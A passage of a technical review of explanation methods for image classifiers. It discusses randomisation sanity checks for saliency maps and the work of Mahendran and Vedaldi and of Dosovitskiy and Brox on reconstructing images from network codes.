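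The label test compares maps from networks trained on the correct labels with maps from networks trained from scratch on shuffled labels. The networks given shuffled labels were trained until they had memorised over 95% of them, but their accuracy on new images was no better than guessing.

The methods under test included the gradient and guided backpropagation, along with several newer ones:

- *Gradient × input* multiplies each derivative by the value of the pixel.
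- *Integrated gradients* adds up the derivatives along a path from a blank image to the photograph, and multiplies the result by the difference between the two images. It can register a pixel whose effect on the score has levelled off.
- *GradCAM* produces a coarse map of regions. It adds up the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, each weighted by its average derivative.
- *Guided GradCAM* multiplies the GradCAM map by the guided backpropagation picture to get finer detail.

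The gradient and GradCAM passed both tests, but guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM failed. In the weight test, their maps did not change on any network or dataset, however many layers had random weights. Guided backpropagation's maps did change in the label test, but they still gave positive values to most of the digit, so a viewer could easily have accepted them as explanations even though the network had learned nothing useful.

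Adebayo and colleagues also tested a network that estimates a child's age from an X-ray of the bones. The guided backpropagation picture for the trained network was virtually indistinguishable from the one for a network with random weights, so a doctor could not have used it to find out what the trained network had learned about bones.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists the deconvnet among the methods that failed the weight test, but Adebayo and colleagues did not test it. The case against the deconvnet comes from Mahendran and Vedaldi and from Nie and colleagues.

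#### Maps that look like edge detectors

The maps that failed resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp transitions in an image without using a trained network. Adebayo and colleagues explain part of the resemblance with a small network that applies one 3 by 3 filter, a ReLU and a sum over the whole image. The derivative at a pixel depends only on which of the nine units around it are active. In a uniform area, the same units are active around every pixel, so the derivative is constant. At an edge, the pattern of active units changes, and the derivative changes with it. Even the plain gradient can therefore trace edges in such a network, but this is not evidence that the network uses those edges to classify.

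#### The choice of similarity measure

The results for integrated gradients and gradient × input depended on how the maps were compared. After randomisation, the shape of a bird was still visible in the maps, and a rank correlation that ignored the signs of the values remained high. With the signs included, the correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers had random weights.

GradCAM's maps from the randomised Inception v3 scored about as high as those of guided backpropagation on structural similarity, a standard measure of how alike two images look. Yet Adebayo and colleagues conclude that GradCAM passes their tests and guided backpropagation fails. Their verdicts thus involve weighing several measures, and they describe the work as a step towards stricter evaluation and not "a verdict on existing methods".

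### Objections to the randomisation tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, agree that a map should depend on the network but dispute that these tests measure that dependence fairly. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so the correct map for a trained network highlights the digit. The map for a random network with reasonable built-in responses to shapes will highlight it too. The two maps are then similar because there is only one thing to highlight, and their similarity can't be used to judge the method that produced them. ImageNet photographs, with one centred object each, may cause the same problem.

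They put this in the language of causal inference. The task affects both the trained network and the images used for the comparison, so it can distort the measured effect of the network on the map. Their solution was to design tasks in which a trained network should respond to different parts of the image from a random one:

- They deleted the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to recognise which digits were incomplete.
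- They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the digit and another to identify the addition, both with 99% accuracy.
- They put two ImageNet photographs side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon. The label always came from the photograph that belonged to a fixed group of five classes, so the network had to ignore the other one. It reached an accuracy of about 77%.

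In all three tasks, guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for the trained and the random networks. In the last two, it also highlighted the correct object. The map from a network trained on the pairs covered the espresso but not the baboon, while the map from a random network covered both. The gradient did equally well. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the tests give no reason to prefer one method to the other, and that a revised test may be so easy to pass that it cannot distinguish between methods.

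Yona and Greenfeld's evidence consists of example images, without the similarity scores that Adebayo and colleagues calculated. The images are enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the trained weights. They do not contradict the finding that it is insensitive to class, because Yona and Greenfeld compared different networks rather than two classes within one network. The espresso result is also consistent with Nie and colleagues' account. If training on the pairs made the convolutional layers suppress baboons, the baboon would disappear from the partially recovered image for every class.

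In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) found a more specific cause for the results of integrated gradients. The method's last step multiplies the averaged gradients by the difference between the photograph and a blank image, which contains the photograph's outlines whatever the network's weights are. They randomised an Inception network in stages and computed the maps with and without this multiplication. Without it, the maps looked random from the third stage on, and their structural similarity to the original maps was about half as high as with it.

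They also tested BERT, a language model, on classifying sentences as positive or negative. The maps changed after randomisation with or without the multiplication. A word's representation has no outlines to carry over, and the method adds up positive and negative values for each word, which largely cancel. The result of a randomisation test on photographs therefore may not hold for other kinds of input.

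Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend comparing maps with and without multiplication by the input. In their experiments on images, the methods that left the backward pass unmodified were sensitive to the weights without it. The comparison does not help with guided backpropagation, which does not multiply by the input.

### Randomisation tests in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the weight test. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, includes it as a measure of whether an explanation reflects the model. The review also describes a later variant that makes the result more stable by averaging it over noisy copies of the input.

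The newer tests confirm that plain saliency maps depend on the network's weights. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of VGG-16 and measured how similar the maps were before and after. Plain saliency scored between 0.19 and 0.42 on the similarity measures. Another method, SplitLRP, scored about 0.99 and 1.00 on two of them, so its maps hardly changed. The researchers acknowledge published criticism of tests that start from the top layers and treat the result as one diagnostic among several.

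Resemblance to an edge detector is not enough to reject a method. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) introduces a method that searches for the pixels sufficient to preserve a network's output, and its maps often trace edges. These edges depended on the learned weights: on 100 ImageNet photographs, maps from the trained network and a fully randomised one had a correlation of only 0.28, and the selected regions overlapped by about 4%.

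Choosing a similarity measure is still a problem. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one smooth map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 to the original after randomisation, which would normally count as a clear failure. But the tenth of the image that the map ranked highest had almost completely changed, with an overlap of 0.109 compared with 0.10 expected by chance. Smooth maps with only positive values have a high cosine similarity even when they highlight different places.

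Better networks have not made the maps reliable either. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) found that explanations did not consistently coincide better with the objects in a photograph when the network was larger. It also included two tests of dependence, one that randomised ten layers of the network and one that shuffled the pixels of the image.

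*Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that a method can pass both the weight and label randomisation tests and still be uninformative for the task at hand. The gradient passes because its values depend on the weights at every layer. Testing whether the pixels it marks matter for a particular prediction requires changing those pixels and running the network again.

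## Mahendran and Vedaldi's inversion: reconstructing an image by optimisation

The deconvnet and guided backpropagation use records of how the network processed the photograph, so it is hard to tell how much of their pictures comes from the photograph itself. In *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014) used the photograph only to compute its code at one layer. They then started from random noise and changed the pixels until the image had nearly the same code. Anything the result shares with the photograph must come from the code or from general assumptions about what images look like.

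### The objective

Let Φ(x) be the code of an image x at the chosen layer and Φ₀ the code of the photograph. The search looks for the x that minimises

E(x) = ‖Φ(σx) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² + λ₁ R₁(x) + λ₂ R₂(x)

The first term compares the two codes. It is 0 when they agree and 1 for an image whose code is all zeros. The constant σ, the typical size of a natural image, lets the search work with small numbers.

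The other two terms are the natural image prior, and λ₁ and λ₂ set their strength. R₁ keeps the pixels within a normal range:

R₁(x) = Σ |xᵢ|⁶

Here xᵢ is a pixel value measured from the mean. Doubling a value's distance from the mean multiplies its penalty by 64, so the penalty falls mainly on extreme values.

R₂ is the *total variation* penalty, which compares each pixel with its neighbours to the right and below:

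R₂(x) = Σ [(x(i, j+1) − x(i, j))² + (x(i+1, j) − x(i, j))²]^(β/2)

It is low for smooth areas and high for pixel-level noise. For colour images, both penalties add up the three channels.

Each iteration runs the current image forward to the chosen layer, then sends signals back to the pixels from all of the layer's units at once. Each unit's starting signal is proportional to the gap between its activation and the target. The pixel values then change in the direction that lowers E, and each step also includes 90% of the previous step. After a few hundred iterations, the search continues with smaller steps until it settles. The final image may not be the best possible one, because E can have many local minima.

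The method needs only derivatives, so it works for any layer. With a different first term, the same objective also covers activation maximisation.

### The exponent of the total variation penalty

Standard total variation has β = 1. With this value, Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructions contained "spikes", isolated dots at regular positions.

If the values along a row of pixels have to rise by 10, the penalty with β = 1 is 10 whether they rise in a single jump or in ten steps of 1, so it does not favour the gradual change. In two dimensions, the penalty for a sharp change depends on the length of its boundary, so it is smallest around a tiny spot. Layers that skip positions or pool depend on some pixels more than others, and the search can match the code by putting spots at those pixels.

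With β = 2, the penalty is 100 for the single jump and still 10 for the ten small steps. The spikes disappear, but real edges are also penalised more heavily and the picture looks washed out. In *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, an extended version of the study, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016) found that β = 1.5 also removes the spikes.

Exponents below 1 match the edges in real photographs better but make the spikes worse. The penalty is therefore a practical compromise and a poor model of what photographs look like.

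### Inverting twenty steps of an AlexNet-type network

Mahendran and Vedaldi used the copy of AlexNet distributed with Caffe. They counted every convolution, ReLU, pooling and normalisation as a separate step, which gives 20 codes per image. They inverted all 20 codes for each of 100 ImageNet validation photographs, using three strengths of the total variation penalty.

The error is the distance between the reconstruction's code and the target code, as a percentage of the average distance between the codes of two of the 100 photographs. If that average were 200, an error of 8.5% would mean the reconstruction's code was 17 from the target code.

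The table gives the average errors for ten of the steps. Bold marks the strength that Mahendran and Vedaldi chose for their pictures.

| Step | λ₂ = 0.5 | λ₂ = 5 | λ₂ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | **10.0%** | 20.2% | 40.8% |
| pool1 | **21.9%** | 30.3% | 54.1% |
| conv2 | **12.4%** | 20.0% | 39.7% |
| conv3 | 14.5% | **14.4%** | 25.6% |
| conv4 | 14.9% | **13.3%** | 23.3% |
| conv5 | 12.6% | 15.4% | **25.7%** |
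| pool5 | 16.6% | 15.5% | **19.0%** |
| fc6 | 12.4% | 14.2% | **18.6%** |
| fc7 | 12.8% | 15.4% | **17.1%** |
| fc8 | 5.3% | 5.9% | **8.5%** |

With the chosen strengths, the error was 20% or less at 16 of the 20 steps. The method had a higher error, 28.1%, on HOG, an older hand-designed descriptor that counts edge directions in small cells. HOGgle, the best earlier method for inverting HOG, had an error of 66.2%.

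Reconstructions from the first few layers were almost identical to the photograph. All the convolutional layers gave reconstructions that still looked like the photograph, though they became fuzzier with depth. Reconstructions from the fully connected layers contained parts similar to those in the photograph, but in a new arrangement. Some of these parts were recognisable even at fc8, where the code consists of only 1,000 class scores. Reconstructions of an abstract pattern that belongs to no ImageNet class also kept some of its distinctive features at every layer.

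The increasing fuzziness comes partly from the smoothness penalty, which blurs edges and is 100 times stronger from conv5 onwards than in the first six steps. Mahendran and Vedaldi chose the strengths partly by eye, because they wanted pictures that people could interpret. At conv5, that choice raised the error from 12.6% to 25.7%. The rearranged parts are better evidence of what the deep layers lose, since a smoothness penalty does not move a beak across the picture.

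### Errors between codes and errors between images

The fc8 reconstructions have the lowest errors in the table but look much less like the photographs than those from conv1. The error is measured in *code space*, so it shows only how closely a reconstruction's code matches the photograph's. The fc8 errors are probably low because fc8 imposes only 1,000 conditions on the pixels, compared with 290,400 for conv1.

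Mahendran and Vedaldi defend this choice in the 2016 paper because they wanted to find images that differ from the photograph but have the same code, and a pixel error would penalise those differences. Dosovitskiy and Brox later trained inversion networks to minimise the error in the image instead, and they reached different conclusions about how well deep layers preserve colour and position. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (2025) also uses a trained network, and treats the similarity between reconstruction and original as a direct measure of the information in the code.

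An error of 10% or 20% might still be large enough to change the network's response. The 2016 paper tested this by classifying the reconstructions. In most cases, with a suitable penalty, the network gave more than 80% of them the same label as the original photograph. This result is reassuring, but the test is not strict, because many images share a label.

Two images with nearly the same code can look completely different. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes an experiment in which Sabour and colleagues altered a photograph very slightly so that its code at an intermediate layer resembled that of a photograph from another class. When they inverted the code, the result resembled the second photograph, although the altered photograph still looked like the original.

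Mahendran and Vedaldi knew of a similar result for SIFT, another hand-designed descriptor. They argued that it did not contradict their findings because it required structured, fine-grained noise that is very unlikely to occur in natural images. On this view, a reconstruction shows only what the code implies about natural images.

### Several reconstructions as evidence of invariance

Since many images can have nearly the same code, Mahendran and Vedaldi ran the search several times from different noise. Differences between the reconstructions, such as in the position of an object, show the layer's invariances, which are the properties of an image that the code does not determine.

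In their clearest example, a photograph of a flamingo, reconstructions from relu7 and fc8 contained several copies of the bird or its parts, at different positions and scales. The codes of these images were close to the code of the original, so the codes at these layers depend little on how many flamingos there are or where they stand.

In 2016, they repeated the experiment with VGG-VD-16, a deeper network. Reconstructions of a spoonbill from a late convolutional layer differed slightly in pose, mainly in the legs, while those from fc7 again contained multiple copies. Some fc7 reconstructions were also enlarged. In one, a monkey's eye was about 20% bigger than in the photograph.

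The reconstructions might also differ because some searches got stuck. To check this, Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted the codes of 24 photographs from 24 starting points each. The errors for the same photograph varied little, with a standard deviation of about 0.02 or less, except with the strongest penalty. They used that penalty for the deepest layers, which show the most striking invariances, so for those layers they relied on the classification test instead.

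Two different images with nearly the same code show an invariance, up to the remaining error. But if all the reconstructions look alike, the search may have missed other images with nearly the same code. Shu (2026), in *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion*, criticises the approach because the starting noise, the penalty and the path of the search select one image out of many.

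Shu's alternative traces the code back through the network using derivatives computed for the original photograph. This ties the result to that photograph but loses the main advantage of the 2014 method, which uses no information about the photograph except the code.

### Weakening the penalty

When Mahendran and Vedaldi made the penalty much weaker, the search still matched the codes very accurately, with the error at fc8 falling from 8.5% to 5.3%, but the results barely resembled natural images. A network can therefore assign almost the same code to a photograph and an unrecognisable pattern.

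The recognisable pictures from the deep layers thus depend on the prior as well as the code. The smoothness penalty selects the smoother images among those that fit the code. It contains no information about flamingos, so if a flamingo's neck appears in a search that started from noise, the neck must have come from the code and is not an artefact of the penalty.

Mahendran and Vedaldi make a similar argument about colour in the 2016 paper. They attribute the large green areas in some reconstructions from deep layers to the network, because the penalty treats all colour channels equally.

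They also asked 13 people unfamiliar with this line of research to compare reconstructions made with no penalty, a weak one and a strong one. Participants saw two reconstructions at a time and picked the one whose content was easier to understand. They preferred some penalty for all four layers tested, and a strong one for the deepest layers. The study supports using the penalty to make pictures legible, but it did not test whether the more legible picture gives a more accurate impression of the code.

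### Reconstructions from part of a code

The search can also match only some of a layer's activations. In one experiment, Mahendran and Vedaldi matched only the central 5 by 5 positions of each layer's feature maps. The penalty flattened the parts of the image that did not affect those activations, leaving a patch of content in the middle.

A block of units covers more of the image than a single unit. A conv3 unit has a receptive field 99 pixels wide, and neighbouring units are 16 pixels apart, so the block covers 99 + 4 × 16 = 163 pixels. At conv5, it covers the full 227 pixels. In some layers the reconstructed patch was much smaller than this theoretical area. This suggests that pixels near the edge of a receptive field have little influence on the unit, though the penalty may exaggerate the effect because it can also flatten areas with a weak influence.

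In another experiment, Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed images from one half of the channels at a time, following AlexNet's split between two graphics cards, which keeps the two groups independent up to norm2. Reconstructions from one group showed blurry areas of colour, and those from the other showed fine detail in light and dark. The training procedure did not require this difference. It is a property of the groups, so it could easily be missed in a display of single units.

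### "How" against "what"

Mahendran and Vedaldi say that the deconvnet shows *how* a network arrived at an output, while their inversion method shows *what* information the output preserves. The deconvnet requires information about activations in the intermediate layers, whereas inversion uses only the final code.

A deconvnet projection, for example, gets the positions of a dog's eyes and nose partly from the switches, which the 2016 paper describes as copying the geometry rather than inferring it. Correct positions in the projection therefore do not show that the upper layer still has information about them. If an inversion from pool5 puts the eyes and nose in the right places, the code must contain that information, because the search used nothing else from the photograph.

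The "what" half of the contrast is therefore sound, as long as one allows for the prior. The "how" half overstates what the deconvnet shows. In Mahendran and Vedaldi's own later tests, the deconvnet's picture hardly depended on the chosen unit, so it explains little about how that unit became active.

### Retained and used information

Inversion can show that a layer retains information, but not that the later layers use it. For example, a layer's code may preserve the colour of the sky even if no class score depends on that colour.

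Experiments on shape and texture show this gap in AlexNet itself. Geirhos and Michaelis (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested networks on images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. A standard CNN classified a cat with elephant skin as "Indian elephant". Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, checked whether the shape was still present inside the network. Their AlexNet chose the texture's class for 32.1% of such images and the shape's class for 19.3%. But a linear classifier trained on the activations of the convolutional layers identified the shape 77.9% of the time and the texture 65.6%, compared with 6.25% for guessing.

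The convolutional layers thus contained more accessible information about shape than about texture, yet the network's classifications followed texture more often. Accuracy on shape then fell through the fully connected layers. The network largely does not recognise objects by their outlines, although a sharp reconstruction from conv5, with every outline in place, could easily suggest that it does.

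Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018) built i-RevNet, a classifier whose steps can all be reversed exactly, so it loses no information about the image before the final stage that produces the class scores. Its top-1 error on ImageNet was 24.7%, the same as a standard ResNet's, but it needed about seven times as many weights. Inverting any of its intermediate layers gives back the original photograph, so the reconstruction can't be used to identify which features matter for the classification. The result is also evidence that a network doesn't have to discard detail layer by layer to classify well, although the AlexNet reconstructions might suggest that it does.

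Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, used a similar network to separate the two kinds of information. Its last layer has as many values as the image. A thousand of them are the class scores, and the classifier does not use the rest. They combined the class scores from one photograph with the unused values from another and ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second photograph but had exactly the class scores of the first. Nearly all of the visible content was therefore in the unused values.

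These images look close to natural ones, so it is harder to argue that such cases require unnatural noise. They also show what the fc8 reconstructions leave out. A search from noise that matches the class scores of a flamingo photograph may produce flamingo parts, but images of something else entirely can have the same scores. Jacobsen and colleagues found the same weakness in ResNet-152, an ordinary network, though there they had to search for the images and matched the scores only approximately.

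Later work confirms that detail survives well beyond the first layers, and in newer networks too. In *Readout Representation*, Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025) added noise to the codes of 64 ImageNet photographs before inverting them. They recovered the photographs accurately from the lower and middle layers of VGG19, even when the noisy code had a correlation of only 0.3 with the original code. They found a similar pattern in the lower layers of CLIP and the lower to middle layers of DINOv2, two more recent image models. They propose defining what a code represents by what can be recovered from it, regardless of what caused it. This definition is coherent, but it concerns only retained information and leaves open whether the later layers would respond to the noisy code as they did to the original.

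To find out whether a network uses a piece of information, one has to change that information inside the network and observe the output. Shu uses inversion to picture a group of features and separately intervenes on those features to measure their effect. In all 48 combinations of model, layer and group size, intervening on the groups that most favoured the network's prediction weakened that prediction more than intervening on random groups did.

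## Dosovitskiy and Brox's inversion networks: training a generator to reconstruct images

Mahendran and Vedaldi's search starts from noise for every photograph and relies on a hand-written penalty to keep the image smooth. In 2015 Dosovitskiy and Brox replaced the search and the penalty with a second network trained to predict a photograph from its code.

### Training the inversion network

They kept the weights of CaffeNet fixed and computed the codes of ImageNet's training photographs at one layer. An up-convolutional network f received each code and produced an image. Training adjusted its weights w to minimise the squared difference between these images and the photographs:

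Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − f(φᵢ, w)‖²

where xᵢ is a photograph and φᵢ its code.

The network for fc8 takes the 1,000 class scores and passes them through three fully connected layers of 4,096 units. It rearranges the last 4,096 values into 256 maps of 4 by 4. Five up-convolutional layers then each double the width and height, from 4 to 128 pixels, and the last layer has three maps, for red, green and blue. Each layer of CaffeNet needed its own inversion network, and training took 15 to 60 passes through the photographs.

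Nearly all of the computation happens during training. A trained network took about 5 milliseconds per image on a graphics card of the time, while Mahendran and Vedaldi had reported 6 seconds for their search, about 1,200 times as long. Because the trained network needs no derivatives of the representation it inverts, Dosovitskiy and Brox could also invert local binary patterns, which a search that follows derivatives cannot do. This older descriptor records only whether each pixel's neighbours are brighter than the pixel itself.

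### The expected pre-image

When a code could come from several different images, training on squared error favours a blurred reconstruction over a sharp one. Suppose a code occurs only with photographs of a thin bright line, with value 200, on a black background, with value 0. The line crosses pixel A in 70% of them and the neighbouring pixel B in the other 30%. If the network always draws the line at A, both pixels are wrong by 200 in 30% of cases, so the squared error summed over the two pixels averages 0.3 × (200² + 200²) = 24,000. If it blurs the line by drawing 140 at A and 60 at B, the average falls to 16,800.

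In general, let pₖ be the share of photographs with this code in which the pixel has the value xₖ. The best prediction m minimises

Σₖ pₖ (xₖ − m)²

Setting the derivative −2 Σₖ pₖ (xₖ − m) to zero gives m = Σₖ pₖ xₖ, the average. The same holds for every pixel, so a perfect inversion network returns

f(φ₀) = E[x | φ = φ₀]

This is the average of all natural images with the code φ₀, weighted by how often they occur. Dosovitskiy and Brox call it the *expected pre-image*. The name is slightly misleading, because an average of pre-images may not be a pre-image. In the example, no photograph has the values 140 and 60.

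Details that these images share stay sharp in the average, while details that differ blur. The amount of blur therefore measures how much the code leaves undetermined. Nash, Kushman and Williams (2018), in *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models*, call this measure useful but coarse, because it does not show which images went into the average. The same blur could come from averaging one dog in many positions or many breeds in one position.

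The blur could also arise because the inversion network is too weak. To check this, Dosovitskiy and Brox trained autoencoders with the same design but let training change CaffeNet's weights too. The autoencoders reconstructed photographs almost perfectly from conv5, and their reconstructions from the fully connected layers were much less blurred. Most of the extra blur with the original weights therefore comes from information that CaffeNet discards because it was trained only to classify images.

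### Colour and position in the deep layers

Reconstructions from the convolutional layers looked very similar to the photographs and lost fine detail gradually with depth. The quality dropped noticeably between conv5 and fc6. Even the blurred pictures from fc8 had the right colours and showed large objects in roughly the right places.

Dosovitskiy and Brox tested whether the fc8 class scores preserve colour by changing the hue of one photograph of a red apple to make a green and a blue version, then inverting the scores of all three. They report that the colour could be recovered precisely. An inversion network could make an apple red from the class alone, because apples are usually red, but blue apples are so rare that the same guess would have been wrong for the blue version. For this photograph, the colour must therefore have come from the scores. The change of hue also affected AlexNet's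 classification, so AlexNet used the colour as well as retaining it.

To find which scores held this information, they inverted each set again, once with all but the five highest scores set to zero and once with only the five highest set to zero. The quality of the picture depended mostly on the scores outside the top five. They connect this with the "dark knowledge" hypothesis that the small probabilities of the wrong classes carry more information than the prediction itself. Since the test compares 5 scores with 995, it shows that the small scores are informative together but provides little evidence about any one of them.

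An inversion network can use information in the class scores that is missing from the class probabilities, although Dosovitskiy and Brox treat the two as equivalent. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, added such constants to the scores of ResNet-152, a much deeper CNN, before inverting them. In a version of the network trained to withstand adversarial alterations, the constant mainly changed the contrast and sharpness of the reconstructed image.

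#### Reducing fc6 to on and off

Dosovitskiy and Brox also tested how much the reconstruction depends on exact activation values. They replaced every non-zero activation in a layer with the same positive value, chosen to keep the code's Euclidean norm unchanged, and inverted the result. The reconstructed image hardly changed at fc7, and especially at fc6. Almost all the information the inversion network recovers from fc6 is therefore contained in the pattern of which of the 4,096 units are active.

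Setting a random half of the activations to zero worsened the reconstructions more. When Dosovitskiy and Brox instead removed the weaker half and reduced the rest to on and off, the reconstructions worsened only slightly, so the exact values seem to indicate which units matter most. The autoencoders' codes were very sensitive to such changes, so the on/off code is a product of CaffeNet's training, which combined classification with dropout (switching off random units).

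### The disagreement with inversion by optimisation

Mahendran and Vedaldi's pictures from the deep layers were sharper, but Dosovitskiy and Brox found that colour and position were completely lost in them. The two groups had inverted nearly the same codes. *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (Dosovitskiy and Brox, 2016) compares the methods by their error in the image and their error in the code. The table gives these errors, in that order, as percentages of the average distance between two different test photographs. The last two rows are for networks introduced in that paper.

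| Method | conv5 | fc6 | fc7 | fc8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search (Mahendran and Vedaldi) | 71 / 19 | 80 / 19 | 82 / 16 | 84 / 9 |
| Inversion network, 2015 | 35 / not given | 51 / not given | 56 / not given | 58 / not given |
| Larger network, squared pixel error only | not given | 46 / 79 | not given | not given |
| Network with three losses, 2016 | 43 / 37 | 55 / 48 | 61 / 45 | 63 / 29 |

Each method does well on the error that it minimises. The search finds an image whose code approximately matches the given one, Φ(g(φ)) ≈ φ, where Φ computes the code and g inverts it. The inversion network is trained to recover the photograph x itself, g(Φ(x)) ≈ x. When many photographs share a code, the network can return only one image for all of them, and that image is their average.

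The priors also differ. The smoothness penalty is the same whether an apple is red or green, on the left or on the right, so the search may end at any combination compatible with the code. The inversion network learns its prior from photographs. If most photographs with a similar code show the apple on the left, the average does too.

The two findings are compatible. Mahendran and Vedaldi showed that images that differ in both colour and position can have nearly the same deep code. Dosovitskiy and Brox showed that, among photographs, the code still predicts colour and position well. Their result is the better guide to how much a code reveals about ordinary photographs, while Mahendran and Vedaldi's search is more useful for finding which image changes barely affect the code.

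Neither error works as a general measure of information. The average of all photographs would have an image error of about 71% (1/√2), because the squared distance between two independent photographs is on average twice the squared distance from one photograph to the mean. The search does worse than that at fc6, although its pictures contain recognisable parts of objects. In *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion*, Rathjens, Reyhanian and colleagues (2024) found the same with an object detector. Reconstructions from the detector's later stages had higher pixel errors than the mean image but showed structured objects.

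The expected pre-image summarises the photographs that share a code, but the code error of 79% in the third row shows that AlexNet gives this blurred average a very different code. That code is almost as far from the target as the code of an unrelated photograph.

### Colours from colourless descriptors

Dosovitskiy and Brox's network often coloured grass and sky correctly from HOG, an edge descriptor without colour information, which shows how much a trained inverter can add to the information in its input. It left some areas, such as people, grey and occasionally got a colour wrong.

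We would expect all three outcomes from an average. Photographs whose edges look like grass are mostly green. Clothes come in every colour, and these average to nearly grey. The average is wrong when an object has an unusual colour for its shape.

The network also recovered brightness, which HOG largely removes by normalising edge strength. To test whether some trace of brightness survived the normalisation, Dosovitskiy and Brox multiplied the input image by 10 and by 0.1, but the reconstruction hardly changed. They suggest that the network infers brightness from the distribution and direction of the edges, and from what the image shows.

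A correct colour in a reconstruction can thus come from the code or from the photographs used in training. Changing the colour in the input and checking whether the reconstruction changes too, as in the apple test, can distinguish the two. Rathjens and colleagues did this on a larger scale by recolouring objects in photographs and inverting several stages of DETR, an object detector. DETR consists of a CNN (ResNet-50) followed by a transformer, a type of network that relates all parts of the image to one another.

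Reconstructions from the CNN's code kept the false colours. The colours faded in reconstructions from the transformer's encoder and had almost disappeared in those from the decoder, where a stop sign recoloured green came out red and a giraffe recoloured grey came out yellow. Reconstructions from ViT, a transformer-based classifier, kept the false colours throughout. When Rathjens and colleagues recoloured whole images, ViT's accuracy fell but DETR's was unaffected. This supports the view that DETR's codes had lost the colour and that the inverter had filled in the usual one.

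### Switching on one class unit

In a supplementary experiment, Dosovitskiy and Brox set a single fc8 unit to a positive value and all the others to zero. They expected the "apple" unit, for example, to produce a stereotypical apple, but the pictures looked more like the average of all the images in a class. The pictures for some classes, such as school bus and bell pepper, were somewhat interpretable, but others were not.

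A network trained to average over photographs can hardly produce anything sharper from a class label. The test also gives the network a code that no photograph has, because real photographs produce a non-zero score for practically every class. The network therefore has no matching photographs to average, and the result depends on how it extrapolates.

The experiment resembles activation maximisation, since it aims to produce a picture of what one unit represents. But it involves no search and doesn't test whether the picture excites the unit. Nguyen and colleagues later added a search in their method DGN-AM, using a generator that Dosovitskiy and Brox developed in 2016 and that produces sharper images.

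### Three losses for a sharper image

Squared pixel error penalises a slightly misplaced detail more than a missing one. The 2016 paper gives the example of zebra stripes. If the network shifts them by one stripe, every pixel is wrong by the full difference between black and white. Plain grey is wrong by only half as much, so it has a lower error even though it looks no better.

Dosovitskiy and Brox therefore trained a new generator G on a weighted sum of three losses:

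L = λ_feat L_feat + λ_adv L_adv + λ_img L_img

- The *pixel loss*, L_img = Σᵢ ‖G(φᵢ) − xᵢ‖², is the squared error from 2015.
- The *feature loss*, L_feat = Σᵢ ‖C(G(φᵢ)) − C(xᵢ)‖², compares the codes of the two images in a fixed network C, called the comparator. They got the best results with AlexNet up to conv5. Small shifts change the conv5 code only a little, while a grey patch lacks the edges and texture that the code registers.
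- The *adversarial loss*, L_adv = −Σᵢ log D(G(φᵢ)), uses another network D, the discriminator, which learns alongside the generator to tell its images from photographs. D(G(φᵢ)) is the probability that D assigns to the image being real. The loss for an image is 2.3 if that probability is 0.1, but only 0.1 if it is 0.9.

Generators trained against a discriminator in this way are called *generative adversarial networks*, or GANs. The discriminator replaces the hand-written penalty as the natural image prior.

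Dosovitskiy and Brox tested different combinations of losses when inverting fc6. With the pixel loss alone, the images were blurred. Adding the adversarial loss made them sharp, but they no longer showed the objects in the photographs, because any realistic image that roughly matched the blurred one would satisfy both losses. Removing only the adversarial loss from the full set made the images very noisy. Removing only the pixel loss caused flaws at the borders and made training less stable, but the method otherwise worked well.

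The full version gave almost perfect reconstructions from conv5 and, for simple objects and landscapes, even from fc8. Its pixel errors are slightly higher than the 2015 network's at every layer (see the table above), but its code error at fc6 is 48%, compared with 79% for a network trained on pixels alone. Dosovitskiy and Brox also fed each reconstruction back into AlexNet, inverted the new code, and repeated this up to 20 times. The full version's pictures changed little over several rounds, while those from the network trained on pixels alone quickly drifted away from the photograph.

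### Attributing sharp detail

The adversarial loss penalises blur wherever it occurs. If the code does not determine the pattern of a dog's fur, the generator still has to produce a particular pattern, and it makes that pattern as sharp as the parts the code does determine. Viewers can therefore no longer use blur to tell which parts the code determined. *Generation as Reverse Encoding* (2026) describes the same effect in image generators, where a separately trained decoder supplies more of the detail as its input becomes more abstract.

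A detail missing from a reconstruction is also hard to interpret. Teterwak and colleagues retrained the 2016 method on the class scores of their adversarially trained ResNet-152 and compared it with a newer GAN that received the same scores. The 2016 method captured colour and texture but lost the shapes of objects, which the GAN recovered. Four people compared 64 pairs of reconstructions with the originals and chose the GAN's 87.5% of the time. The scores therefore contained information about shape that the older generator did not use.

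A classifier may assign a convincing reconstruction to a different class from the original photograph. Teterwak and colleagues fed reconstructions back into the networks that had supplied the scores. Among photographs that each network had classified correctly, the adversarially trained ResNet-152 gave the reconstruction the same class in 54% of cases, and the standard ResNet-152 did so in 49.3%. About half of the reconstructions had therefore lost something that the classifier relied on.

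#### Several images for one code

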